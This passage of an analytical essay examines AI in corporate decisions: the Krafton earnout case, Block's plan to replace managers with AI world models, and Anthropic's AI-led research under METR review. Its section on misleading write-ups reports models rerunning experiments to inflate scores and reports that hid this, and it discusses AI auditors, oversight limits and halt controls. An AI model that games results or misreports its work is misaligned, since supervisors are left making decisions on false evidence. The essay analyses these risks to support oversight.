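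Kim's use of ChatGPT left the court an unusually clear record of what he wanted. Executives have always discussed such plans with trusted colleagues, often without writing anything down. On the day of ChatGPT's first answer, Kim also asked Maria Park to phone him, which would leave no transcript unless someone recorded the call.

In many countries, legal privilege lets people keep their lawyers' confidential advice out of court. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, explains that Kim's chats weren't privileged because the advice didn't come through a lawyer. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, warn a little more cautiously that chats with AI "may not be privileged" and that the law is changing quickly. They add that deleting chats can make matters worse, and advise companies to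 have a policy on how long to keep them.

Dhanawade and colleagues say the chats reveal Krafton's intentions, but Krafton would probably have lost without them, because the judge could also rely on the finance team's forecasts, Maria Park's warning and Kim's own messages. Most of the ruling is about what the contract meant by dishonesty and operational control. It sets no new legal standard for using AI. Gioino reports that the judge said executives should use independent human judgement and not outsource decisions to AI, but the opinion contains no such remark.

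The court also did not treat ChatGPT as a party that could share the blame. Krafton had signed the contract, so it was responsible for breaking it, wherever the plan came from. Kim had asked for the plan and his company had carried it out, which left little room for the disputes over responsibility that Besio and colleagues describe. Responsibility would have been easier to dispute if a system had left Maria Park's warning out of Kim's briefing, because he could then have said that he never knew about it.

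Executives may learn the wrong lesson and delete their chats sooner, or send their questions through a lawyer. A company can make deletion harder by having executives use accounts whose records they can't erase themselves. Those records would help a court or an internal investigation, but they would stop a plan like Kim's only if someone with the power to intervene read them in time.

The studio's contract gave it that power, but using it took a lawsuit and 258 days. A technical safeguard might have been faster. If changes to the Steam account had required approval from both companies, the studio could have gone ahead with its August launch unless Krafton persuaded a judge to stop it.

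## Block and Meta: replacing managers' reports with an AI model of the company

At Krafton, the chief executive asked a chatbot for a plan but got most of his facts from his staff. Jack Dorsey wants AI to supply the facts too. He runs Block, the American company behind Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money, and Square, which handles payments for shops and restaurants. In February 2026 Block announced about 4,000 job cuts. A month later Dorsey published a plan to run the company without permanent middle managers.

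Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reportedly has an AI agent that gets him answers he would otherwise have to get through layers of staff. The agent informs only him, while Dorsey's system is supposed to inform everyone at Block.

### What Dorsey and Botha think managers are for

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board, argue that companies have hierarchies mainly to carry information. They start from the "span of control", the number of people one leader can manage, which they put at three to eight. A Roman legion of about 5,000 men therefore needed several layers of officers, who gathered information from below and relayed decisions from above. Each extra layer slowed the information, but removing one left each officer with too many men to manage.

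Dorsey and Botha think AI ends this trade-off, because a system can now keep an up-to-date picture of an entire business without managers relaying it. Their plan has four parts:

- Capabilities are basic financial services such as payments, lending and payroll.
- World models are AI-maintained pictures of the business. The company world model covers Block's own work: what staff are building, what is holding them up and where the resources are. The customer world model covers each customer and merchant, based on their transactions.
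- The intelligence layer combines capabilities into an offer for a particular customer.
- Interfaces, such as Cash App and Square, deliver the offer.

For example, the system might detect that a restaurant is running short of cash before a seasonal dip. It would put together a short-term loan, adjust the repayments and offer it before the owner looks for one. No product manager would have decided to build that offer. If the system couldn't make an offer because Block lacked some capability, Block would learn from the failure what to build next.

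The company world model is built from the records that remote work produces, such as messages, code, documents and recorded meetings. These records are less reliable than the payments behind the customer world model. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world", and a payment is harder to fake than a status update. But that is a reason to trust the customer model, and managers mostly pass on the kind of information that goes into the company model. Even a payment shows only what somebody did, not why. A café owner who takes out a loan may be opening a second café or failing to pay the rent on the first.

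### Three roles and very few layers

The plan leaves three roles for people. Individual contributors build and run the systems, or sell the products. A "directly responsible individual", or DRI, owns a problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days and can pull in people from other teams to solve it. Player-coaches help colleagues improve while still doing the same kind of work themselves.

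In a podcast interview, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey estimated that at most five people stood between him and any other employee. He wanted to reduce that to two or three in 2026, and ideally to none, with all 6,000 staff reporting to him. The table shows what this would mean if Block's organisation chart branched evenly, which no real chart does:

| People between Dorsey and the furthest employee | People reporting to each manager | Managers below Dorsey |
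| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4 | about 1,500 |
| 3 | 8 or 9 | about 700 |
| 2 | 18 | about 340 |
| 0 | 6,000 report to Dorsey | none |

Having three people in between would take Block just past the span that Dorsey and Botha say a leader can manage. Going down to two would require AI to cut the time a manager spends on each person by more than half. Some of that time goes to collecting updates, which a world model could plausibly replace. But a player-coach who gives 18 people an hour each would spend 18 hours a week on that, and is also supposed to write code.

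Managers also do work that has little to do with carrying information. In Garicano's model of the firm, they exist because they know how to solve rare problems. AI may take over much of this too, since an engineer can ask a language model about an odd error instead of a manager. It is harder to see how AI would replace managers in settling disputes. Suppose two DRIs want the same six lending engineers. The world model can show where the engineers are working, but both DRIs already know that and still want them. Somebody has to decide which problem matters more, or have already given the system a rule for deciding.

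In *The purpose of hierarchy is autonomy*, Jones (2026) is attracted to the idea of a large company with only three layers: a leadership team, some operating units and the teams doing the work. The essay's title also suggests that hierarchy can give teams autonomy, a use the Roman example leaves out. A team that has agreed its goals and budget with a manager can get on with the work, while a team that reports directly to the chief executive may have to defend its choices every week.

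### Earlier companies without managers

Firms have tried to do without managers before. Zappos, an online shoe retailer, removed management titles under a system called Holacracy, in which self-organising groups share out the work. Dorsey and Botha note that Zappos lost many staff, that Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, and that Valve, a video game company, found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people.

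Their explanation is that these companies removed the hierarchy without replacing what it did. Brian Halligan, who co-founded the software company HubSpot and hosts the podcast, also abolished titles and organisation charts about four years into building HubSpot. He brought them back after about nine months because staff hated the change. He now thinks HubSpot lacked a system with enough information to help people decide.

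The explanation is reasonable, but these cases don't test it. Staff may have left Zappos because nobody told them what was going on, because they could no longer expect promotion, or because they disliked the meetings. A world model would help keep staff informed, but it wouldn't bring back promotions. Zappos also offered severance pay to people who didn't want to stay, which makes the departures even harder to interpret.

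Block had a modest success of its own when Dorsey removed conventional titles about a year after founding Square and called everyone a "lead" of something. The company has kept this system, but it also kept its managers, so the change is weak evidence about the new plan.

### The February cuts

Block shrank from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000, according to the shareholder letter quoted in Reportify's *BLOCK(SQ)* (2026). Dorsey said the business was strong and that AI tools and smaller, flatter teams had together changed how to run a company (Munis, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, 2026).

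Dorsey described to Sequoia how the company chose the number. After AI coding tools improved sharply in December 2025, he and his senior team agreed they would build Block differently if they were starting again. They then estimated how few people they needed to keep the services running, how few to satisfy regulators, and how few to keep growing while they rebuilt the company. They allowed for some extra people in case of mistakes, and Dorsey admits they made some. The process took less than three weeks.

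The world model therefore had little to do with the biggest decision of the reorganisation. A small group of people made it while much of the company's work was still hard for its leaders to see. Dorsey expects such decisions to be easier once more of that work is "legible" to the system. He also calls the harder part of the project, world models that can explain causes and predict results, a research bet. So Block dismissed many of the people who passed information along before it had finished building the system meant to do that job.

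Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* suggests that the February layoffs weren't the only ones, but gives little indication of how large any later cuts were. In its second-quarter letter, Block attributes its lower staff costs to the February changes alone.

### Faster code

Block reports in its first-quarter letter to shareholders, included in its *Form 8-K* (2026), that engineers were each making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January. It also reports that incidents per change were down more than 70% from a year earlier, and that a tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes almost by itself, with people only approving the release.

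Some of the increase in changes per engineer could come from dismissing engineers who made fewer changes than the rest. If Block dismissed 40% of its engineers, and they had been making no changes, the average for the rest would rise to 1.67 times its old level without anyone working faster. Even this extreme assumption leaves a gap of about 1.5 times to explain. The AI tools probably sped people up, although they may also encourage engineers to split their work into more and smaller changes.

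The fall in incidents started well before the cuts. The rate was just over 40% lower than in the fourth quarter of 2025 and just over 70% lower than in the first quarter of that year, so it had already roughly halved by the end of 2025.

None of these figures measures the company world model. A good coding tool can help an engineer write code faster whether the firm has five layers of managers or none. To learn whether the world model replaces managers, Block would need to measure things like how long a team waits for a decision, or how often two teams discover they have built the same thing.

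It's also hard to tell how people at Block use the model day to day. Dorsey says staff now bring working prototypes to meetings instead of slides, but that again is about the coding tools. In July Block released Buzz, a workspace that AI agents join as members and that logs every action under the agent's own identity (PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026)). Longport's *Block (Trans): Guidance raised, but Q4 growth eases to mid-teens*, a summary of a call with investors, describes Buzz as part of an effort to give the whole company a more unified context and memory. Buzz is the closest thing to a working company world model that Block has described.

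Most of these accounts come from Block's executives and Botha, who have an interest in the plan's success. Block also has a commercial reason to promote the plan. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that Block has launched Builderlab, a platform based on Buzz that offers its internal AI tools to other companies. Dorsey has said other businesses can copy his strategy (Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Engineers who have lost their manager could say much more about whether the system answers the questions they used to ask that manager.

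### Why the profits don't settle it

Block's results since the cuts have been good. 商傳媒 interprets lower spending on product development and higher gross profit as a sign that AI is making up for the lost staff. But the growth began before the cuts, and a large part of it came from lending. The figures below come from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Growth is over the same quarter a year earlier.

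| Quarter | Growth in gross profit | Growth in new consumer lending | Adjusted operating income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2025 | 18% | 51% | $480 million |
| Q4 2025 | 24% | 69% | $588 million |
| Q1 2026 (cuts in February) | 27% | 82% | $728 million |
| Q2 2026 | 25% | 59% | $864 million |
| Q3 2026 | 22% | 40% | $923 million |

Growth in gross profit and lending peaked in the quarter of the cuts and has slowed since. In the second quarter, gross profit was $629 million higher than a year earlier. The accounting category that includes lending contributed $387 million of that increase, or about 62%.

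Gross profit also overstates Block's performance as it lends more, because Block counts bad loans as an operating expense, which is not deducted from gross profit. Its losses on transactions, loans and money owed by consumers nearly doubled in the second quarter. In the third quarter they were $601.7 million, 66% more than a year earlier (品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026)). Block attributes the second-quarter increase mainly to higher loan volumes and says the share of loans going bad remains healthy.

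Adjusted operating income does subtract those losses, and it still rose by $443 million in the third quarter. Lower payroll must explain some of this. Spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million, which saved about $80 million, less than a fifth of the increase. The total saving is probably larger because people in other departments left too. But any company that dismisses 40% of its staff saves on salaries, whether or not AI takes over their work. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also point to steady consumer spending.

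Under standard accounting rules, Block made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter. Its operating income in the second quarter was $447 million, slightly less than a year before, while the adjusted figure rose 57%. Much of the difference was restructuring and legal costs, which the adjusted figures leave out. Like the lending, the legal costs are a poor basis for judging the plan.

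The results are evidence against the prediction that Block would quickly fail without 4,000 of its people. They are less informative about slower damage, because a payments company can run for several quarters on software and customer relationships that departed staff built, and nobody would yet notice if junior engineers had stopped learning. Block would have learned more by removing a layer of managers from some teams six months before others and comparing the teams, but it reorganised everyone at once.

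### Other firms cutting layers

Many firms say they are cutting management layers, and Block is an extreme case. Munis reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, partly to remove layers, and that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% of employees said their employer had cut management layers.

That 41% is a share of employees, who can report what happened at work but may not know why. The share of firms can be very different. If one firm with 9,100 staff removes a layer and nine firms with 100 staff each do not, 91% of the employees work at a firm that has cut layers, but only 10% of the firms have done it. Still, the figure suggests that the experience is common, particularly in large firms.

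*How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function* (Meyer, 2026) cites a late 2024 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 20% of organisations would use AI to remove management layers, including over half of their middle managers, before 2027. A forecast isn't evidence that firms have done this. It also combines two claims that need separate tests, that firms remove managers and that AI makes it possible. Firms also removed managers in the 1980s, and computers got much of the credit on weak evidence. A useful study would compare how management layers change in firms that adopt AI and in similar firms that don't, and would check whether the managers' work disappeared or moved to other people.

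### Which decisions people keep

Dorsey and Botha leave a decision to people when it is an ethical one, when the situation is new, or when a mistake could destroy the company. When Halligan suggested in the podcast that AI would make most of the decisions, both disagreed. Botha said AI would help people stay aligned while management set the goals. Dorsey said it would give people more context, and that ideally customers would make most of the decisions through what they asked for.

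This limit depends on somebody noticing that a decision belongs on the reserved list. Offering one restaurant a $5,000 loan is routine, but offering similar loans to 100,000 restaurants just before a recession could be the most important decision Block makes that year. If the system treats them as 100,000 routine decisions, no person may see the combined decision. Unlike a rule about individual loans, a limit on the total that the system can lend without approval would catch this.

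Block's software releases raise a similar problem. People have formal authority over Builderbot's changes because they make the final decision. But AI tools reviewed over 90% of proposed changes in early April, and by June agents were helping to write and review nearly all of them. A person who approves a change because another AI tool found no fault with it is not using an independent channel. The falling incident rate suggests that this has worked so far. The evidence would be more reassuring if Block also reported how many changes people reject, and how many of the released mistakes a person could have caught.

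### Who configures the company world model

A division head who reports to Dorsey can select facts that suit the division. Botha hopes that a system built on Block's records will replace such politics with "just ground truth". But a record of everything people at Block wrote down is not the same as the truth about Block, and people choose how the system turns that record into an answer.

Some work leaves no record. An engineer whose child is ill may tell a manager but is unlikely to write it where thousands of colleagues can search. The world model then contains three missed deadlines and no explanation, much as Amazon's scanners recorded a gap without its cause. Dorsey and Botha accept that people sense things the model can't, such as "the feeling in a room", and expect staff to correct the model. That works for facts people are willing to share, but when they want to keep something private,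 somebody like a manager has to know the reason and be able to say "leave this one alone" without explaining why.

Powerful people can also keep things out of the records. At Krafton, Changhan Kim asked a colleague to phone him on the day ChatGPT gave its unwelcome answer about the earnout. Dorsey says he kept discussion of the February cuts to a very small group. He had good reasons, but an employee who had asked a company world model that month about the plans for their team would presumably have got an answer that left out the cuts, the most important fact. If a system logs junior staff thoroughly and senior staff selectively, it is mainly senior staff who can use it to understand what is happening in the company.

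Dorsey told Sequoia that anyone in the company could have the same access to information as he does, and that directors could question the system between meetings. But Block runs its AI on one internal platform that also handles permissions, and somebody must also decide who may see salaries, harassment complaints or an unannounced acquisition. These restrictions are necessary, but an answer can look complete when the system has left out half the records because the user lacks permission to see them. If the system displayed a notice that it had withheld some records, the user would at least know to ask a person.

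Then there are the goals. Botha told Sequoia that management would set the system's "objective function", the measure of success that it tries to increase. He suggested some combination of growth, gross profit per employee and customers' willingness to recommend the product. The weights in that combination can settle a dispute such as the one over the six lending engineers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system scores two projects out of 100:

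| | Profit | Customer satisfaction | Total if profit counts for 50% | Total if profit counts for 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expand lending | 90 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Fix common complaints | 50 | 90 | 70 | 66 |

If a tenth of the weight moves from satisfaction to profit, the engineers go to lending. The DRI for complaints may see only that the project came second. Under the old system, an executive would have had to tell the DRI about the decision and perhaps listen to an objection. Whoever sets the weights has authority over hundreds of such choices without appearing to make any of them.

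A badly chosen goal can also reward a company for the wrong thing. If a firm dismisses 40% of its staff and gross profit stays the same, gross profit per employee rises by 67%. A system that ranked options by this measure would therefore tend to recommend more dismissals, at least until profit fell. Dorsey and Botha could reply that human executives also pursue bad measures, and that a written formula is easier to criticise than an executive's instincts. That is a good reply if staff can see the formula, because they could then argue about whether profit should count for 50% or 60% instead of about whom the boss favours.

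AI vendors have less control over how Block uses AI than they have at many firms. Block said in its second-quarter letter that it can switch between different vendors' models while keeping its own data and software. It therefore depends less on the limits any one vendor trains into a model, although vendors may all train in similar limits. This also leaves more control with the people inside Block who choose and configure the model.

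### Answers for everyone or for the chief executive

An agent that serves only Zuckerberg, the chief executive, should make him more likely to learn the facts himself, and so shift real authority to him from the managers whose reports he used to need.

But Zuckerberg would also be the only person reading the answers, which makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the agent's answer is that a project is late because the team is short of engineers, when the team is actually waiting for the legal department. The team would know this was wrong, but it never sees the answer and may get four engineers it doesn't need. When reports passed through a chain of managers, at least one of them might have noticed the mistake.

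Under Block's design, the team could ask the same question and see the same mistake. This may be the best argument for giving everybody access, and it holds even if the system isn't especially accurate. But people have to get the same answer to the same question, they have to look, and somebody has to fix the record when they complain. A chief executive who uses a private agent could get part of the benefit by sending its answer to the team before acting on it.

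Everyone at a company can have the information without having control. Dorsey told Sequoia that he regrets delegating too much at Block, and that he now sees himself as an extra check on whether the people around the system are steering it correctly. If all 6,000 staff reported to him, there would be no manager in between with the standing to protect a team from his bad ideas. An engineer would have far more information than before and could make many small decisions without asking. On a large decision, the engineer might know exactly why Dorsey was wrong but could only take the argument to Dorsey himself.

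## Anthropic: a company whose AI does and measures its research

Block wants everyone in the company to learn what is going on from an AI system. At Anthropic, the company's AI, Claude, also does much of the work and helps measure how much it does. Since the work is AI research, its results include the next version of Claude.

Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from the company's October securities filing. In June the share was about 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but somebody has to check it. If engineers spent the same hours on review as in 2024, each line would get about 2% as much review time as it did then.

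Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. A programmer can write every line of an experiment that somebody else chose, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of who decides what Anthropic tries next. A closer measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic published the estimate in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

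### Claude's estimate of Claude's share

People supervised the projects that Claude "led," so an employee could have the right to stop or redirect one. The 26% is therefore closer to a measure of real authority than of formal authority.

Anthropic based its estimate on its own models' ratings of the work. What the estimate means depends on which work the raters count as led by Claude. Suppose a researcher asks why a model is bad at long calculations, and Claude designs twelve experiments, runs them and proposes a fix. If the raters count this as led by Claude, people may still be choosing nearly all of Anthropic's research questions. If they count it as led by the researcher, the 26% describes a much bigger change.

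Using models as raters is practical because people couldn't read the records of that much work. But the rater is similar to the model that did the work, so it may overlook the same things, and it depends on what that model wrote down.

We can work out how much rating errors might matter. Let t be the true share of work that Claude leads, s the probability that a rater recognises such work, and f the probability that it wrongly credits Claude with work a person led. The reported share is then

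ts + (1 − t)f.

Suppose Claude led 20% of the work, and raters correctly credited it with 90% of that work but also wrongly credited it with 10% of the rest. They would report that Claude led 26%. But raters that made those errors in February would have reported at least 10%, even if Claude had led nothing. They reported under 1%, so a constant tendency to give Claude too much credit can't explain the rise.

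The tendency could have grown, though, because projects like the one with twelve experiments are the hardest to classify and were probably rare in February and common by August. The rise is therefore better evidence than the exact level. Anthropic could check the level by asking people to rate a random sample of the projects without seeing the models' ratings.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

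### Choosing the next experiment

An organisation chart may show who can approve a project or its budget, but it rarely shows who has the right to choose the next experiment. An approved project can involve hundreds of experiments, and whoever picks them largely determines what the company finds out.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models make these choices. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposed an experiment, read the results and proposed another. In every attempt, the same separate coding agent ran the experiments on one AI chip for up to 40 hours of computing.

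The researchers also recruited 24 experts, many of whom had recently worked at leading AI laboratories. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and limits, and the best attempt became the standard.

To compare a model with the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the computing time the expert needed for a given score by the time the model needed. On average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the best expert, though by how much is uncertain.

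An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123. This difference gives a company a strong reason to let the model choose experiments even if it is only as good as the expert.

The efficiency with which the best models reach a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

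The tasks also suited the models in that each had a clear score that a program could calculate within minutes, whereas researchers often have to work out how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

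An auditor built on Opus 5.5 looked for cheating and flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions. The researchers checked everything the auditor did flag, but those checks could only catch false alarms. If Opus 5.5 tends to overlook some kinds of cheating, the auditor may have missed them in Opus 5.5's work.

*TasteVal* gave the models their problems, and picking a problem is a different skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 research proposals by language models with papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish in 2026. The proposals matched the papers far more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the concrete approach. This need not contradict *TasteVal*, where models were good at the practical part, because *IdeaTaste* measures how closely models resemble researchers, and an approach that nobody pursued may still work.

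Anthropic tested Claude on difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

### Write-ups that oversold the results

A manager who lets a model choose the experiments also has to rely on its account of the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

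Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch AI accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Their written reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

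Suppose a method has no effect and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will typically beat the true average by about 1.5 points. A manager who sees the best score without the other nine will think the method works.

The strongest experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a later version of the model in Epoch AI's test, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

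Epoch AI's researchers caught the problem because they checked every result and could read the models' reasoning. They tested only one invention, so the 15% is a poor guide to AI research in general. The misleading write-ups are more worrying for a company like Anthropic, because people then have to check results themselves, which uses up much of the time the models save.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

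METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that its staff also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

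Their conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Bot Mutiny gives the estimates:

| How METR estimated the pace | Compared with the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
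| Index scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores of all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain. The guess is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because models that write code quickly and waste fewer experiments can speed up research a great deal without inventing anything.

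METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. These were probably Anthropic's own models, in which case METR relied on Claude for part of its study of Claude's effects.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

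Mowshowitz thinks this implies that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outside reader can't tell which interpretation is better, so this is another case of uncertainty absorption.

### The August report and the threshold

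Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR was also allowed to read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

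The public sentence matched the central estimate but omitted the qualification a reader would most have wanted, much as the caveats disappear in Hill's example of a briefing.

Some of the disagreement may also come from using different baselines. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's main estimate compares it with the pace in an earlier period. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by only about 1.7. Research can therefore be twice as fast as before but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, though this rough calculation ignores the help researchers already got from AI in the earlier period.

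In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further in November and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

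Under the policy, Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated progress if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

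Anthropic could therefore accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that the August report was wrong. Counting expectations is sensible in a warning system, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast about models they haven't seen, and Anthropic wrote the policy, holds the data and decides whether the threshold applies.

### Who sets the direction

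Anthropic's leaders have the formal authority to choose its direction. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on the company's stock market filing, the founders will largely run it through a special class of shares until enough of them leave. But Anthropic's leaders can't pick every experiment. If Claude tries five approaches to a problem and reports only the one it prefers, the leaders can fund or reject that approach without knowing whether another deserved the money.

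They can keep more control through the computing budget. For example, a company that reserves a fixed share of its chips for safety research still sets that priority, even if Claude chooses all the experiments. Anthropic's published measurements include how it allocates computing, which makes such decisions easier for outsiders to follow.

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making power people should give to AI. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Their companies compete with Anthropic, so they had a commercial reason to take that position as well as any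 principled one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

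Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and notices if the car goes somewhere else. It is less clear for research. Picking one experiment is a task, but a thousand such choices can determine what kind of AI a company builds. If its leaders had no particular kind in mind, as may be the case, they have nothing to compare the result with.

### Who can check the reports

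Anthropic's employees have the best access, but they are short of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

For an employee with a 40-hour week, the 6-to-1 ratio means 240 hours of agent work. Ten hours of checking would allow two and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This is probably unavoidable, but an employee then sees only what the tool picks out, and in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents, problems could go unreported even when each agent did its own job.

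Anthropic said in response to the Axios story that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. If this works, it removes the danger that Claude deliberately deceives its supervisors or resists correction, but it doesn't give them more time to read. Epoch AI's test is also a reason for caution, because the write-up by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, left readers with a false impression. Whether or not that counts as undermining oversight, a supervisor who believed the write-up would have made the wrong decision.

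METR's staff gave Anthropic an independent source of information for a few months, though they relied partly on the company's own data. Almost nobody else can repeat their work. In November the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

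A second evaluator could reduce the trade-off by reading the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publishing its own estimate. Competitors would learn little more than they know now, while the public would find out whether the two evaluators reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's plan to bring in several organisations would make this possible if they work separately.

### Who can stop the work

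Neither METR nor the committee can order Anthropic to stop a training run. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to bring in would verify safety practices and report incidents. This could put pressure on the company, but its leaders would still decide whether to stop a run.

OpenAI has described in more detail how it stops work. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

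The 35 seconds start when somebody orders the halt. If a model does something dangerous at midnight and an employee notices at nine the next morning, the halt accounts for about a thousandth of the delay. A faster halt is useful mainly if people or monitoring software also detect trouble quickly.

The person who notices a problem must also be willing to act. If a missed emergency harms the company 100 times as much as a needless halt, the company should stop the job whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%, even though nearly all of its halts may then be false alarms. An employee who expects blame for each false alarm will wait for much better evidence. NaviHealth's coordinators reportedly had reason to do the same before departing from a forecast.

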